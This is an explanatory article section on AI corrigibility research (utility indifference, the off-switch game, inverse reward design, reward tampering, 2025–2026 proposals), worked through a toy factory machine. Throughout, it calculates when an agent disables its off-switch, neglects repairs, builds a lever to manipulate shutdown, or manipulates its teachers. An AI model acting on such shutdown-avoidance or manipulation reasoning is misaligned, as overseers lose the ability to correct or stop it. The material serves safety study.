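The corrected machine has no reason to keep the switch working. Suppose the cable that carries the operators' signal is loose, and fixing it would lower the machine's score from 20 to 19. The machine will leave it loose. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists preserving the switch as the first requirement of a solution, and compensation doesn't meet it. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give up its ability to shut down for any gain, however small. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it won't put any effort into making the machinery obey a shutdown command.

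Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that removing the switch could even be useful, because its parts might serve another purpose. If the machine could make half a unit more with those parts, removing the switch would score 20.5.

The correction can also reward the machine for *managing the news*. Suppose the second day's metal is equally likely to be good, which allows 20 red units, or useless. The average is still 10. The machine can give up 1 unit to build a lever that flips the switch whenever the metal is bad. The switch then stays off only when the metal is good, so $f$ compensates the machine as if good metal were certain. Its expected score rises from 20 to 29, although the lever does not improve the metal. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent unable to reach its shutdown button might respond to bad luck by doing damage so that people would press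 it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate the compensation from what the agent knows just after the change. The machine would then gain nothing from the lever, because it would already know that bad metal meant no red units. But they acknowledge that their method has another weakness. An agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction, so it has no incentive to keep it.

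### The off-switch game

All of these agents treat the objective in the file as final. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead considers a robot that tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off. The paper proves that if the person always decides correctly, proposing the action is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action might be good or bad.

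In the two-day example, let the machine's goal be to make the colour its operators want. It assigns probability 1 to their wanting red on the first day and 0.9 to their wanting red on the second. If the operators use the switch only when they want blue, leaving the switch alone is worth 20, because the machine will make the right colour on both days. Disabling it is worth 9 + 0.9 × 10, or 18. Because the switch now provides useful information, the machine would also give up some reward to repair the cable.

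People make mistakes, however. Suppose the operators choose the wrong colour 5 percent of the time, and the machine foresees that they will switch it to blue. It treats this as evidence that they want blue and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

| Initial belief that they want red | Belief after foreseeing the switch | Allow | Disable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 32% | 16.8 | 12.2 |
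| 99% | 84% | 11.6 | 17.4 |
| 100% | 100% | 10 | 19 |

At 99 percent, the machine calculates that the operators are probably making a mistake, and it disables the switch. At 100 percent, it gets the same scores as the machine with a fixed objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot certain of what a person wants will defer only if the person never errs. Refusing to defer is sometimes desirable. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

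Making the robot less certain than its evidence justifies would strengthen its incentive to defer but make the robot less useful. In their calculations, this loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. In their model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were another, the robot might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and decide for itself.

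### Reading a reward function as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same idea to the reward file. Designers usually choose a reward by picturing certain situations and making sure it works in those. The file is therefore good evidence about what they want in the situations they considered, and poor evidence about anything else. If $\tilde w$ stands for the weights in the file, $w^*$ for the weights the designer really wants and $\tilde M$ for the environment the designer had in mind, the method assumes

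$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w, \tilde M\,]\big)$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ measures the features of a path $\xi$, such as how much grass it crosses. The expectation is the true value of the behaviour the file would produce. A higher $\beta$ means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$.

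In a POMDP file, a forgotten penalty looks the same as a deliberate zero. A robot can address this problem by considering the designer's environment. If that environment contained no lava, adding a lava penalty to the file would not have changed the robot's behaviour there, so the robot can infer that the missing penalty is not evidence of whether lava is acceptable.

The researchers tested the method on simulated grids. The designer's grid was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test grids were 5 percent lava. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. A planner that took the reward literally often crossed lava, while one that used the inferred probabilities mostly avoided it. Both planners did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes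 labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal planner. Inference also became harder, because the method had to fit a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to behaviour based on the classifier's labels.

The inference alone would not have protected the robot. If a planner can't learn more about the reward as it acts, maximising expected reward over many possible reward functions gives the same plan as using their average. The researchers therefore departed from expected utility and had the planner assume the worst of the sampled reward functions at each step. A robot that plans this way avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. The paper suggests that the robot should ask the designer about such cases, an approach that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops.

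### When the list of possible objectives is wrong

A machine's design can make it certain about some aspect of what its operators want. If it considers only shades of red as possibilities, nothing the operators do can persuade it that they want blue. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is unsure what satisfies people but certain that it should maximise their internal satisfaction. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist people who tried to stop it from drugging them.

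Carey built small games to show how a single programming error can have this effect. In one, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to a person, and a safe one is worth 1. The robot has a 10 percent chance of having a sign error that makes it value the bad outcome at +54. A robot with the error takes the risky action whatever the person says, even if told to shut down. The bad outcome therefore happens 5 percent of the time and lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, which is more than the person can gain from the other outcomes.

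If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, the person can expect 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the states in which the button works, the faulty robot avoids them and the person incurs the loss again. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on a complete and correct list of human values.

An agent that learns from people also has an incentive to influence what they teach. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that an agent that accepts amendments to its objective may manipulate people into removing limits on its score. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, discuss one protection, in which the agent predicts what the reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and maximises that function. The agent can't gain by manipulating the user,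 but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) presents a way to convert almost any goal into one that accepts updates. The agent chooses each action by the reward it would predict if it could block updates without losing reward. In the example, leaving the switch alone scores 20 and disabling it scores 19. The agent maximises this prediction one step at a time, so it gains nothing now from influencing its later goals. Hudson proves that the converted goals also discourage deliberate self-modification, and reports that they led to corrigible behaviour in grid worlds and in language models given them in a prompt.

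*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses the missing incentive to maintain the switch. It divides the objective into five parts, ranked in this order: deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task, so no number of red units could compensate for a loose cable. Strict ranking has a drawback, though, as it did for the cars that never left their parking spaces. Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what could use its resources to check the button repeatedly.

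Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that being able to correct an objective matters more as planners improve. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based on outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, because a safe objective would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what people want. LeCun's fixed intrinsic cost would be such an objective if it scored only outcomes. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and suitably limiting the agent's capability makes the agent both safe and useful.

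### An explicit objective or a model of oneself?

A planner resists a change to its objective only if its world model includes the change and how it would affect the planner's later actions. The planner must also score those actions by its present objective, look far enough ahead, and have some way to interfere. Writing the objective in a separate file doesn't create any of these conditions.

The planning shortcuts in earlier examples could remove the incentive to disable the switch by accident. A planner that looks one day ahead scores 10 for allowing the switch and 9 for disabling it, so it allows it. If the switch had a 40 percent chance of happening, an exact planner would disable it, because disabling it scores 19 and allowing it has an expected score of 16. The version of FF-Replan that keeps only the most likely outcomes would assume the switch won't happen and leave it alone. Replacing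 either shortcut with a better planner could therefore make the machine harder to correct, even if its objective stays the same.

An agent can also have the incentive without a separate objective. *Human Control* (2023) notes that agents trained to maximise long-term reward often have a reason to avoid shutdown, because it would end their reward. The agent may not need an explicit world model either. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of SARSA and Q-learning, two related algorithms that learn the value of actions from experience, suggesting that some versions of SARSA take changes to the reward function into account, while Q-learning ignores them. But an explicit objective makes it easier for engineers to choose which objective to use when scoring the future, or to add compensation.

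None of the deployed or tested planners described earlier appears to represent its own objective in its world model. ACAS X tracks aircraft and the current advisory but not its cost table, so engineers can routinely replace the table. MuJoCo MPC simulates robots and objects, and DINO-WM predicts what a camera will show. Bratman and colleagues' critic can change the planner's reward at every step, but the planner treats the current reward as permanent, like Everitt's ignorant agent. The rocks-and-diamonds grid, which DeepMind released as software, does let an agent change the reward settings, but it is a toy environment built to study the problem.
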